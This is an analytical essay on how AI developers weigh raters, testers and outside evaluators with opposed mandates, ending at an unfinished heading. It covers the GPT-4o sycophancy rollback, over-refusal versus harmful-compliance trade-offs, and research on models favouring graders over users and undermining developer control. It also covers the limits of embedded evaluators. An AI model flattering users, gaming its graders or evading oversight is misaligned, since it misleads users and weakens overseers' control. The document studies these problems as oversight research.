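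The researchers randomly placed about half of 473 plants under new rules for two years. They assigned each of these plants an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the researchers paid auditors according to their accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

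Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a false pass. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time. The difference remained when the researchers compared the same auditor's reports under the two systems, so better auditors don't explain it. The plants also reduced their pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The experiment tested all the changes together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. Without repeat visits, for example, a plant could still bribe an auditor it had not chosen.

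An AI developer could copy some of this. If an insurer testing a chatbot before release picks the reviewers and can drop them, the reviewers have a reason to be lenient. An outside body could instead assign reviewers at random and pay them a fixed fee from a central fund. It could also pay red-teamers whether or not their attacks succeed, and have someone else repeat a sample of those attacks.

Repeat visits worked in Gujarat because a second team could measure the same pollutant. A second reviewer can check whether a letter states a medical fact without evidence, but no instrument can measure whether the letter is better than a cautious explanation. A second review of that question would only compare one person's judgment with another's.

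### The case for hiring partisans

The Gujarat reforms tried to make the auditor independent of both sides. By contrast, Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) argue in *Advocates* that a decision-maker may learn more from two people who each defend one side. Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) explain and extend Dewatripont and Tirole's model in *Sequential Advocacy*.

For the insurance assistant, the decision might be whether to make it bolder, make it more guarded or leave it alone. There may be evidence for boldness, such as patients who won appeals with the assistant's letters, and evidence for caution, such as letters with false claims. The decision-maker should change the assistant if only one kind of evidence turns up, and leave it alone if both or neither do. The decision-maker can't observe the effort that goes into searching, and a contract can't specify what counts as good evidence, so pay can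 depend only on the final decision.

Under these terms, a neutral investigator who finds both kinds of evidence is paid the same as one who finds nothing, because both outcomes lead to the same decision. Suppose each search costs the investigator $100 in effort and has a 40% chance of finding something. If the investigator is paid only when the assistant changes, one search gives a 40% chance of payment and two searches give 48%. The second search adds only 8 percentage points, so the payment has to be at least $1,250 to make it worthwhile. At that payment, the expected cost is $600. If each search had a 50% chance of success, the second would add nothing, and no payment of this kind would be enough.

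Two advocates each search for one kind of evidence and are paid only if the decision favors their side. Each wins 24% of the time, so a payment of about $417 covers the $100 of effort on average. The expected cost for both is $200, a third of the neutral investigator's cost for the same information.

The result requires a separate decision-maker who hears both sides, advocates who cannot forge or hide evidence, and evidence that is worth the cost of finding it. Beniers and colleagues show that when evidence can arrive in stages, the decision-maker has to pay more, because an advocate may give up once the other side has found something. Having one side search before the other reduces the cost but takes longer. *Partisan Advocates* extends the argument to contracts that also reward the information itself, and still finds that partisans cost less than impartial agents.

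Kobayashi and Froeb (2000), in *Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes*, use a different model and reach a less favourable conclusion, that neither system is always better. In their model, each party presents its most favourable piece of evidence, while a neutral investigator reports the average. If the assistant wrote a hundred letters, an advocate might show the best one and a gatekeeper the worst, and the decision-maker would learn little about the other 98.

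Ordinary reward-model training meets few of Dewatripont and Tirole's conditions.

| Condition | Comparisons | Red-team transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| A separate decision-maker hears both sides | No, training combines the labels by formula | Only if someone also looks at evidence of needless refusals |
| Each side searches for evidence | Rarely, since raters usually judge the responses they are given | Yes |
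| Nobody can forge or hide evidence | No, a false label looks the same as an honest one | Partly, since others can repeat an attack but may never hear of failed ones |
| Pay depends on which side wins | Usually not | Sometimes it depends on finding a failure, which is close |

The difference in the first row matters most, because when an advocate and a gatekeeper disagree about the MRI pair, their comparisons contain verdicts without reasons. Training gives both verdicts the same weight, even if the advocate has found a deadline that the patient is about to miss and the gatekeeper has found nothing. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument therefore supports using people with opposed mandates to collect evidence, but gives no reason to expect a good reward from pooling their labels.

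A developer could follow the model more closely by asking the advocate and the gatekeeper for evidence instead of labels. The advocate might submit the insurer's appeal rules, and the gatekeeper might submit a letter in which the assistant invented a diagnosis. A third person would read both and choose between the responses, and only that choice would enter the training data. This would cost far more than an ordinary comparison, so it would make most sense for rubrics and reference labels, where one decision can affect thousands of scores.

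## Who is entitled to settle the conflict

A person who hears evidence from both an advocate and a gatekeeper still needs some right to choose between them, as does a developer who sets the weights on two reward models. Coyne argues that most developers never make clear why their raters' judgments should count, and that the reason affects how they should choose, instruct and check those raters.

### Three accounts of what raters are for

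On the simplest account, which Coyne calls extension, raters apply the designers' own judgment to cases that the designers have no time to decide themselves. If the designers think a rater got a case wrong, this account gives them no reason to let the rater's decision stand.

On the evidence account, raters tell designers something they may not know, either a fact, such as whether a dose of medicine is safe, or a community's view, such as whether its members find a word offensive. Designers who disagree with the raters still have a reason to reconsider.

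On the authority account, the designers have a reason to follow the raters' decision because of who the raters are, even if the designers think the decision is wrong. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature". A lone rater has no such authority, but Coyne thinks a group can acquire it if its members are a random or representative sample of the public and the developer agrees to accept their decisions.

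| | Extension | Evidence of facts | Evidence of public opinion | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom to select | People who judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge | A representative sample, or people who know the public's views well | A random, representative group |
| How to check the labels | Agreement with the designers' reference labels, or among raters | Agreement among raters | Neither kind of agreement | Neither kind of agreement |
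| How to combine them | A majority verdict is usually enough | A majority verdict is usually enough | Keep the percentages | By whatever rule is fair, perhaps majority rule |

Agreement among raters is a poor check in the last two columns because a representative group should disagree about as much as the public does. Percentages matter for public opinion because a majority verdict would hide a result such as a 60–40 split.

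Coyne considers some mixtures incoherent. A developer can't claim that raters have independent authority while removing those who disagree with the designers. Extension and evidence usually conflict too, because raters can't follow both the designers' idea of harm and an independent standard where the two differ. They are compatible when the designers themselves want to get the facts right or follow the community. Authority and evidence combine more easily, as when people accept a jury's verdict partly because it is likely to be correct and partly because the jurors were chosen at random.

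Vague instructions can produce a mixture of standards by accident. OpenAI told InstructGPT's raters to make sure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that a rater could judge this by company policy, the community's standards or their own, and suggests that such confusion may partly explain why raters often agree so little.

### What the accounts imply for opposed mandates

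Coyne doesn't discuss raters whose jobs put them on opposite sides, but the three accounts have fairly clear implications for them.

Suppose an insurer building the assistant hires both the patient advocate and the compliance reviewer. On the extension account, any conflict between them is settled by the insurer's rule. If they disagree about the MRI pair, the insurer has given them conflicting instructions and has to say whether it wants the assistant to draft appeals. Pooling their labels could produce a policy that nobody at the insurer chose.

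On the evidence account, each rater testifies to what their job has taught them. The advocate may know that patients often miss the deadline for an appeal, and the reviewer may know which statements have led to complaints. Neither job provides special knowledge of how bad a lost claim is compared with an unfounded statement, yet choosing between A and B requires that comparison. The developer would learn more by asking each rater about the facts separately.

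Adding more raters from the same side helps little. If 11 raters are each right 60% of the time and err independently, their majority is right about 75% of the time. But 11 gatekeepers who all fear blame for the same mistake will tend to make the same errors, so their majority may be hardly more reliable than one of them.

On the authority account, the job alone doesn't give either rater standing to settle the conflict, because an employer picked them and they don't represent the public. The insurer has some claim to decide what goes out under its name, and Coyne gives weight to companies' property rights and reputations. But the claim is the insurer's, and the reviewer only exercises it. An advocate elected by patients would have a better claim to speak for patients, but not for other policyholders, whose premiums also pay for scans.

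Majority rule is also harder to defend when the camps are fixed. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept defeat if they may win on other issues. If gatekeepers always outnumber advocates, the advocates can expect to lose every time the two groups disagree.

### Two developers' choices in 2022

InstructGPT's developers said openly that they were "aligning to our preferences" as researchers and, by proxy, to OpenAI's. They wrote the instructions and answered raters' questions about hard cases in a shared chat room. When hiring raters, they compared candidates' answers with their own and, according to Coyne, applied a "soft" cut-off at 75% agreement.

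Whether an advocate passes such a cut-off depends on how many test items set a patient's interests against a company's. Suppose an advocate disagrees with the designers on all of those items and agrees with them on the rest. The advocate scores 80% and passes if those items make up 20% of the test, but scores 70% and fails if they make up 30%. In the second case, the designers would remove the advocate for doing the job properly, although on the extension account they would be right to do so.

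Anthropic wrote in the same year that its goal was "not to define or prescribe" what helpful and harmless mean. It mostly let its raters interpret the words and did not select them for agreement. Coyne reads this as an example of the evidence account, because the company hoped to benefit from varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd". Anthropic also kept a Slack channel to discuss hard cases, which Coyne thinks diluted the raters' independent judgment, perhaps unavoidably.

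Anthropic's approach gave raters more freedom but no clear right to decide for anyone else, since nobody had chosen them to represent the public. OpenAI's approach at least made clear who was responsible for the result.

### Putting the decision in writing

OpenAI now publishes many of these decisions in the Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. The company released the first version in 2024 and reorganised the document in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the reason was that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address.

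The five values can't settle every dispute because they often conflict, as Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026). The main method for resolving conflicts is still the "chain of command", which ranks instructions by authority. OpenAI sets boundaries that nobody else can override. Below OpenAI, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), companies that build applications on the models direct them within those boundaries, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Weaker defaults apply when nobody has asked for anything different.

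Under these rules, the answer to the MRI question would depend largely on who had built the application, and the advocate and the reviewer would have no say in it. If an insurer told its assistant not to draft appeals, that instruction would normally outrank the patient's request. If a patients' organisation had built the assistant, or the patient was using ChatGPT directly, the model would normally write the letter. A default in favour of truthfulness would count against stating that the scan was medically necessary, and one of OpenAI's firm boundaries could override either party.

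OpenAI employees decide what the company's Model Spec says. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change, and a broad group from across the company approves the final text. Legal, policy, safety and product staff all contribute. The company says these colleagues can often reach consensus once they write down a trade-off precisely. It also argues that smarter models will still need written rules, because intelligence alone doesn't determine which trade-off to make between values.

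Publishing the rules has an advantage over leaving the choice to raters because outsiders can quote a rule and object to it, whereas a preference dataset usually doesn't include the reasons for a rater's choice. But OpenAI says that the Spec doesn't contain every internal policy distinction and that its models don't yet fully follow it.

OpenAI's tests of compliance show how this changes the raters' role. Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe 596 prompts that cover 225 points in an earlier version of the Spec. An AI grader reads the Spec, the model's response and a short rubric, then scores the response from 1 to 7. It repeats this five times, and the response passes if the median score is 6 or 7. People label sample responses to check the rubrics. When a person's label differs from the result based on a rubric, reviewers consider whether the rubric, the grader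 or the person was wrong. This fits the extension account, under which a rater can be wrong about what the company meant.

The models tested in March 2026 passed between 72% and 89% of the time. GPT-5 Thinking scored highest, but it was also the grader, so its score may be inflated. The test measures whether a model follows OpenAI's rules, not whether those rules treat patients or insurers fairly.

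Written rules are least useful when their only examples are easy cases. Mowshowitz's main criticism of the new Spec is that many of its added examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A rater or an AI grader still has to use judgment in those cases.

### How much choice principles leave

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measured how often a list of principles fails to settle which response is better. They used 21 principles, such as avoiding racism and being helpful, and pairs of responses from two safety datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF and the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data. GPT-4o judged each pair under one principle at a time and could say that neither response was better.

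The researchers sorted the pairs into three groups. In a conflict, at least two principles favour different responses. In a consensus, at least one principle favours a response and none favours the other. The remaining pairs are cases of indifference, where no principle favours either response.

Principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. Raters also have to choose without guidance when every principle is indifferent, so their discretion covers more pairs than that. The percentage also depends on how many principles are used, because, as Buyl and colleagues explain, adding principles tends to reduce indifference but increase conflict.

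Raters also chose against the principles' consensus in 28.9% of such cases in Anthropic's data and 14.4% in PKU-SafeRLHF. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. There is a "consensus" even when one principle favors a response and 20 others favor neither, so a rater may have disagreed with only a single judgment by GPT-4o. The raters also weren't working from this list of principles, and Anthropic's were red-teamers using their own idea of harm. Some of the 28.9% is probably noise.

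The researchers used the Bradley–Terry formula to give each principle a weight based on how often raters sided with it when principles conflicted. In Anthropic's data, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism, sexism and cruelty had the highest weights, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech had some of the lowest, as one would expect from raters whose task concerned harm. The raters did not side with any principle in every conflict, so they in effect applied a rough order of priority that nobody had written down.

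That order carried over to reward models better than to chatbots. Two reward models trained on Anthropic's data ranked 14% and 21% of the pairs of principles differently from the raters. The researchers then used reward models of this kind to train two small language models, and asked the language models to judge the same responses. They ranked 71% and 44% of the pairs differently from the raters, slightly more than before the training, though the changes were within the margin of error. Developers therefore can't assume that the side that prevails in the reward model will also prevail in the chatbot. This doesn't prove that the training failed, because how a model judges text may not match how it writes.

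Buyl and colleagues compare raters to judges, who also have to weigh conflicting principles. But judges work within a system of precedent and review, while a rater's choice can affect millions of conversations without anyone reviewing it. The researchers recommend that datasets record difficult choices and the reasons for them. For the MRI pair, this would preserve the advocate's point about the deadline and the reviewer's point about the missing medical records.

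### Choosing the jury

Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the choice of people explicit. A model learns to predict how each rater in a dataset would label a new item. Whoever uses the system then decides which people or groups should determine the result and in what proportion. As Coyne quotes them, Gordon and colleagues accept that no classifier can please every user and that "we have to make a choice".

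For the insurance assistant, a practitioner might seat a jury of seven patient advocates and five compliance reviewers. If each group votes as a bloc, this jury picks response A, but it would pick B if the numbers were swapped. Critics can then argue about how the seats are divided instead of having to guess how staffing affected the result.

The main objection to jury learning is that whoever allocates the seats largely decides the outcome. A practitioner could also try several juries and keep the one that gives the preferred answer. Coyne classes jury learning under authority because its authors emphasise who votes, but a hand-picked jury doesn't meet Coyne's own condition that the group be random or representative. The jury would have a better claim to settle the conflict if the developer fixed the seats by a public rule before seeing any verdicts. Even then, the jurors' votes would be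 predictions, and the real people might vote differently after hearing the arguments.

### Asking the public

A developer can also ask the public what the rules should be. For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where values differ. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their choices. A model given the Model Spec ranked the same responses, and people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. The disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

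The 80% does not cleanly measure support for the Spec. OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on data related to human preferences, so the model might have agreed with people fairly often without the Spec.

OpenAI turned the disagreements into proposed changes and reviewed them internally. Participants did not vote on the final proposals. OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest on grounds of principle or feasibility. It also said it was less likely to change rules higher up the chain of command.

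On Coyne's accounts, the participants were witnesses to public opinion, because OpenAI kept the right to overrule them. It had reasonable grounds for keeping that right, since participants judged single conversations and, as OpenAI points out, had no occasion to consider risks such as large-scale political manipulation. Coyne warns that companies that advertise outside authority while keeping control can make responsibility for harm appear to shift to someone else. OpenAI, however, described its internal review openly and listed legitimacy among the project's limitations.

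Condensing public input can also remove the disagreement it was meant to reveal. In *CoVal*, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) released about 15,000 criteria that these participants had rated or written across 986 prompts. The full set keeps conflicting opinions, but a shorter version keeps only up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt. On a question about the economics of polygyny in rural Senegal, one participant wanted no religious commentary unless the user asked for it, and another wanted relevant Islamic context. Neither request appears in the shorter version.

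If advocates and gatekeepers wrote criteria for the MRI question, the same procedure could drop "draft the appeal", "don't argue the patient's case", or both. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects participants' dominant views. In a follow-up study with nearly 1,000 people, scores from both versions matched the crowd's combined ranking on about three quarters of comparisons, but individuals' choices only a little over 60% of the time.

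Collective Constitutional AI goes further by having an outside group choose the principles that an AI model then applies. Coyne says the group is chosen because it is representative or has some other quality that makes it legitimate. The AI grader then extends the group's judgment instead of the developer's, which gives the public more power than a survey that a company can overrule.

The main difficulty is that choosing principles doesn't settle how to apply them. Buyl and colleagues tested 21 principles, which were the project's seed statements, and found that they conflicted in 15–20% of pairs. If the public endorsed both helping patients and avoiding unsupported claims, an AI grader would still have to choose between A and B. To keep control of that choice, the public would have to rank its principles or rule on a sample of hard cases.

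### Dividing the question

Coyne recommends splitting a judgment into parts and using a different process for each. In the MRI case, whether an appeal has a deadline is a question of fact, so the developer should ask people who know. The assistant's tone is mostly for the insurer to decide. The hardest part is whether an insurer's assistant should help a customer challenge the insurer's own decision. Reasonable people may keep disagreeing about that, and Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate then. The insurer's ownership of the assistant and the need for someone to be clearly responsible favour extension. The effect on patients, who have no say in the insurer's rules, favours a representative body whose decision the insurer agrees to accept.

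Someone still has to decide how much each part counts. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains such a weighting, and that developers can ask whether extension, evidence or authority should determine it. This is a fair answer to the objection that splitting the question creates the problem, but it doesn't identify who makes that choice. Unless a law or contract gives the choice to someone else, the developer makes it.

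## Opposed mandates in evaluations and release decisions

After a developer settles how much each side's labels count in training, it faces the same choice again before release. Testers with different mandates look for different failures. When a model improves on one test but gets worse on another, someone has to decide which result matters more.

### Two failure rates and one weight

Red-team tests count how often a model complies with harmful prompts, which is the kind of failure a gatekeeper is hired to stop. Over-refusal tests count how often it refuses harmless ones. XSTest, which Röttger, Kirk and colleagues introduced in 2023, contains 250 safe prompts that resemble dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a computer program). It also has 200 unsafe prompts for contrast. A developer needs both kinds of test because a model can get a perfect score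 on red-team tests by refusing everything, or on over-refusal tests by refusing nothing.

Suppose a developer has to choose between two models and adds up their failure rates, so that a lower total is better.

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful prompts | 2% | 6% |
| Refuses harmless prompts | 12% | 3% |
| Total with equal weights | 14 | 9 |
| Total if harmful answers count double | 16 | 15 |
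| Total if harmful answers count triple | 18 | 21 |

X is 4 points better than Y on harmful prompts and 9 points worse on harmless ones. The two models tie when a harmful answer counts 9/4 = 2.25 times as much as a needless refusal. Y wins at any lower weight and X at any higher one, so whoever sets the weight determines which model wins.

The developer could set pass marks instead. A 5% limit on harmful compliance would rule out Y and a 10% limit on needless refusals would rule out X, so if the developer set both limits, it could release neither.

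The choice is easier in the experiment by Chehbouni and colleagues, where adding the red-teaming data raised GPT-2's refusals by about 61 percentage points on unsafe questions and 34 on safe ones. If every reply to an unsafe question that isn't a refusal counts as harmful, the version with the added data is better as long as a harmful answer counts for more than about 0.56 of a needless refusal. An advocate and a gatekeeper could probably both accept that result, but they might well disagree about X and Y.

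The weight of 2.25 applies to a test with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a mix very unlike ordinary use. Suppose one real request in a thousand is harmful and the failure rates stay the same. In a million requests, X would give 20 harmful answers and Y would give 60, while X would refuse about 119,900 harmless requests and Y about 30,000. Choosing X would therefore prevent 40 harmful answers but add about 89,900 refusals, or roughly 2,250 for each harmful answer prevented. That tradeoff could be good if the harmful answers explain how to make a weapon, and bad if they are mildly rude. Even weighting the two percentages equally would treat one harmful answer as equivalent to 999 needless refusals.

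Someone also has to decide which prompts are harmful. Suppose the test has 1,000 prompts of each kind, and 50 of the harmless ones ask for a letter appealing against an insurer's refusal. X refuses all 50 and Y writes all 50 letters. If a compliance team then persuades the developer to move these prompts to the harmful set, the results become:

| | Model X | Model Y |
|---|---|---|
| Complies with harmful prompts | 20 of 1,050 (1.9%) | 110 of 1,050 (10.5%) |
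| Refuses harmless prompts | 70 of 950 (7.4%) | 30 of 950 (3.2%) |
| Total with equal weights | 9.3 | 13.6 |

X now wins with equal weights, although neither model has changed. If a developer published both rates, readers could apply their own weights, but they would need to see the prompts to notice this kind of reclassification.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

When users liked a new version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, but expert testers had doubts about it, OpenAI sided with the users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update went wrong.

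OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec, and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

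Sycophancy here means trying to please the user. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI says that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the problem worse.

A small change in weights can be enough to make a flattering answer outscore an honest one. Suppose the main signal scores the honest answer 0.2 higher, while users' ratings score the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the main signal has a weight of 0.8 and the ratings 0.2, the honest answer wins by 0.06 (0.16 − 0.10). If the weights are 0.7 and 0.3, the flattering answer wins by 0.01 (0.15 − 0.14). These numbers are invented, since OpenAI's account doesn't give the real weights.

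Before the launch, OpenAI's automated evaluations of the update, including those of the model's behaviour, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions with other users', people seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also talked to the model at length, a step OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off.

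None of these reviews measured sycophancy directly. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers didn't mention it explicitly. Some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style.

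OpenAI therefore had to decide whether to hold back an update with good results because of a few people's subjective impressions. It launched the update because users had responded well, and later said that this "was the wrong call".

The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a user's message, to reduce the damage. On Monday it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first explanation, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction more weight.

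The second account, on 2 May, also promised changes to the review process. OpenAI said it would:

- treat problems such as deception, unreliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence is only qualitative and user tests look good
- add tests for sycophancy to the launch process
- give more weight to hands-on testing
- sometimes let volunteers try a model before release
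- announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations

The expert testers and the users were answering different questions. The testers were supposed to judge whether the model behaved as the Model Spec intended, and the Spec explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The users had no such instructions and rated their own conversations, where flattery can be pleasant. On Coyne's extension account, the testers' doubts should have counted for more because their job was to apply the company's own standard. The users' ratings were good evidence of what people enjoyed in the short term but weaker evidence of whether the model was good for them.

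This case doesn't prove that expert testers should always have a veto. OpenAI doesn't say how many of them had doubts or how strongly users preferred the update. The case is well known because the launch failed, and testers may have disliked other updates that turned out fine. OpenAI has promised to block launches on qualitative evidence, but someone must still decide when a tester's unease is serious enough.

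### How expert evaluations settle disagreement

When experts judge a model, the developer has to turn their opinions into one result. If the experts disagree as widely as the three psychiatrists did about a chatbot's replies, the result can depend heavily on the method the developer uses.

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, tests models on 5,000 health conversations. 262 physicians wrote rubrics for the conversations, and an AI model checks each response against the rubric's criteria. Most criteria apply to only one conversation, so they reflect the judgment of whoever wrote that rubric. If one physician would give 8 points for urging a patient to appeal and another would subtract 4, the score depends on which of them wrote the rubric.

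OpenAI also made a smaller version with 34 criteria on which physicians had reached a consensus. Its score is easier to defend because several physicians have agreed on what it measures, but it leaves out whatever they could not agree on. If they were split on whether an assistant should draft appeal letters, the test would not include a criterion for this, and a model could get full marks whether or not it drafted them. The short version of OpenAI's public survey on values had the same weakness.

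In STAR, a red-teaming method that Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at Google DeepMind described in 2024, two raters first judge whether a conversation broke a rule and explain their answers. If their ratings are far apart, a third rater, the arbitrator, reads both explanations and gives a separate judgment. STAR's designers keep these disputed cases and treat the disagreement as useful information rather than noise.

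When raters have opposed mandates, this has a clear advantage over a majority vote. In the MRI case, the arbitrator would learn that the advocate was worried about a deadline and that the reviewer had found an unsupported medical claim. Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for advocates includes a similar figure, a separate decision-maker who hears both sides before choosing.

The arbitrator may also have a mandate. If a developer drew 80% of its arbitrators from compliance and they always supported their colleagues, gatekeepers would win 80% of the disputes with advocates. STAR's results show that the choice of person matters, because raters from a particular demographic group were more likely than others to judge that a conversation about that group broke a rule. A developer could reduce the problem by choosing arbitrators who serve neither side and recording all three judgments, so that others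 can check whether the arbitrators usually favour one role.

### Evaluators inside the company

All these judgments can come from people the developer employs, and the developer can ignore them, as OpenAI did with its expert testers. An outside evaluator could make the judgments harder to ignore by publishing the test results. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both let outside evaluators work inside their companies, but kept some control over what the evaluators could see and publish.

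In October, Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users or competitors. The company therefore gives evaluators private access and has them share their evidence and conclusions. The update also says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate.

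According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received workspace, company equipment and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic has compared them to bank examiners who work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information, and it decides what falls within those categories.

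METR published its first results from this kind of access on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks and held about 15 interviews. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of AI models.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators say they could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence they found most informative. They could tell readers about the redactions and identify which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence. Anthropic told them it was removing confidential information that could speed up other developers.

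Anthropic did not stop METR from disagreeing with it in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the company's models from July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thinks it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold. This is some evidence that the ban on vetoes works, although one mild disagreement doesn't show what would happen to a finding that threatened a major release.

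Outsiders still can't check how METR reached its conclusions. When the chair of a British parliamentary committee wrote to Anthropic about the redactions, White (2026), the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused to supply the unredacted report. In a letter of 4 December, White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

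Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, doubts that METR is independent enough, arguing that it has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. METR has since published its disagreement with Anthropic, which weakens the suggestion that it can't act as a check at all. The point about authority still stands, because METR can warn the public about a model but cannot stop its release.

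### What OpenAI's evaluators can see and publish

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September 2026 that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access". Two months later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Their access is narrower than the promise suggested. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

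Each assessor has a different task. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run so far, and can set its own priorities within the access it gets. Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing the company's tests for problems such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire will study what happens inside the models during training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks this looks much like contract work. He welcomes the programme overall but says it doesn't meet Altman's promise.

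Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training encourages models to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would notice if they tried. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI in which, as reinforcement learning progressed, models could increasingly favour a grader's preferences over users' instructions or the stated preferences of OpenAI's leadership. A model that has learned to please graders may also do well on a test that uses similar graders, so evaluators have good reason to look at how a developer trained a model as well as at its scores.

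The agreements differ in what the company can keep out of a report.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veto | None over findings | OpenAI can block what its staff say in discussions, unless Apollo can establish it independently | Transluce may not publish any results on internal-only models |
| Redaction | Anthropic decides what falls within predefined categories | OpenAI may request it for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
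| What the evaluator can disclose about limits | Whether Anthropic made redactions, and whether findings depended on them | How redactions or a refusal to confirm staff statements affected its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask evaluators to delay publication. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles from September that give laboratories time to fix problems before a report comes out. This makes sense for a security flaw that attackers could exploit, but if the flaw is in the model's behaviour, people could use a new model for weeks before they learn what the evaluator found.

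The ban on publishing about internal-only models could matter more than the delays. If Transluce found a serious problem in a model that OpenAI used only internally, it could not tell the public, but the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full, unredacted findings. If Transluce has a dispute about access, it can also take that to the committee.

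Control over access can restrict an evaluator more than redaction does. METR has seen the evidence missing from its report, and readers know that it is missing, but an evaluator who never sees the evidence may not know what to ask for. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages.

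OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list. But by 4 December, Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot. According to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026), the restrictions could prevent Apollo from determining whether OpenAI's models can act against users.

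The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Anthropic signed in September 2026, may bring more outsiders into AI companies. According to Anthropic, the companies that signed it pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI presents its four assessments as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and Mowshowitz finds this claim plausible.

The audit experiment in Gujarat stopped plants from choosing or paying their auditors and had a second team repeat some readings, which suggests looking for similar safeguards in such agreements. METR and Transluce take no payment from the companies, which removes one reason to be lenient. But Anthropic and OpenAI chose their own evaluators, and OpenAI must also approve the members of Transluce's team. An evaluator that wants to be invited back has a reason to avoid offending the company, even without a fee. Repeat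 checks would also be difficult, because a second team would need access to evidence the company keeps private.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

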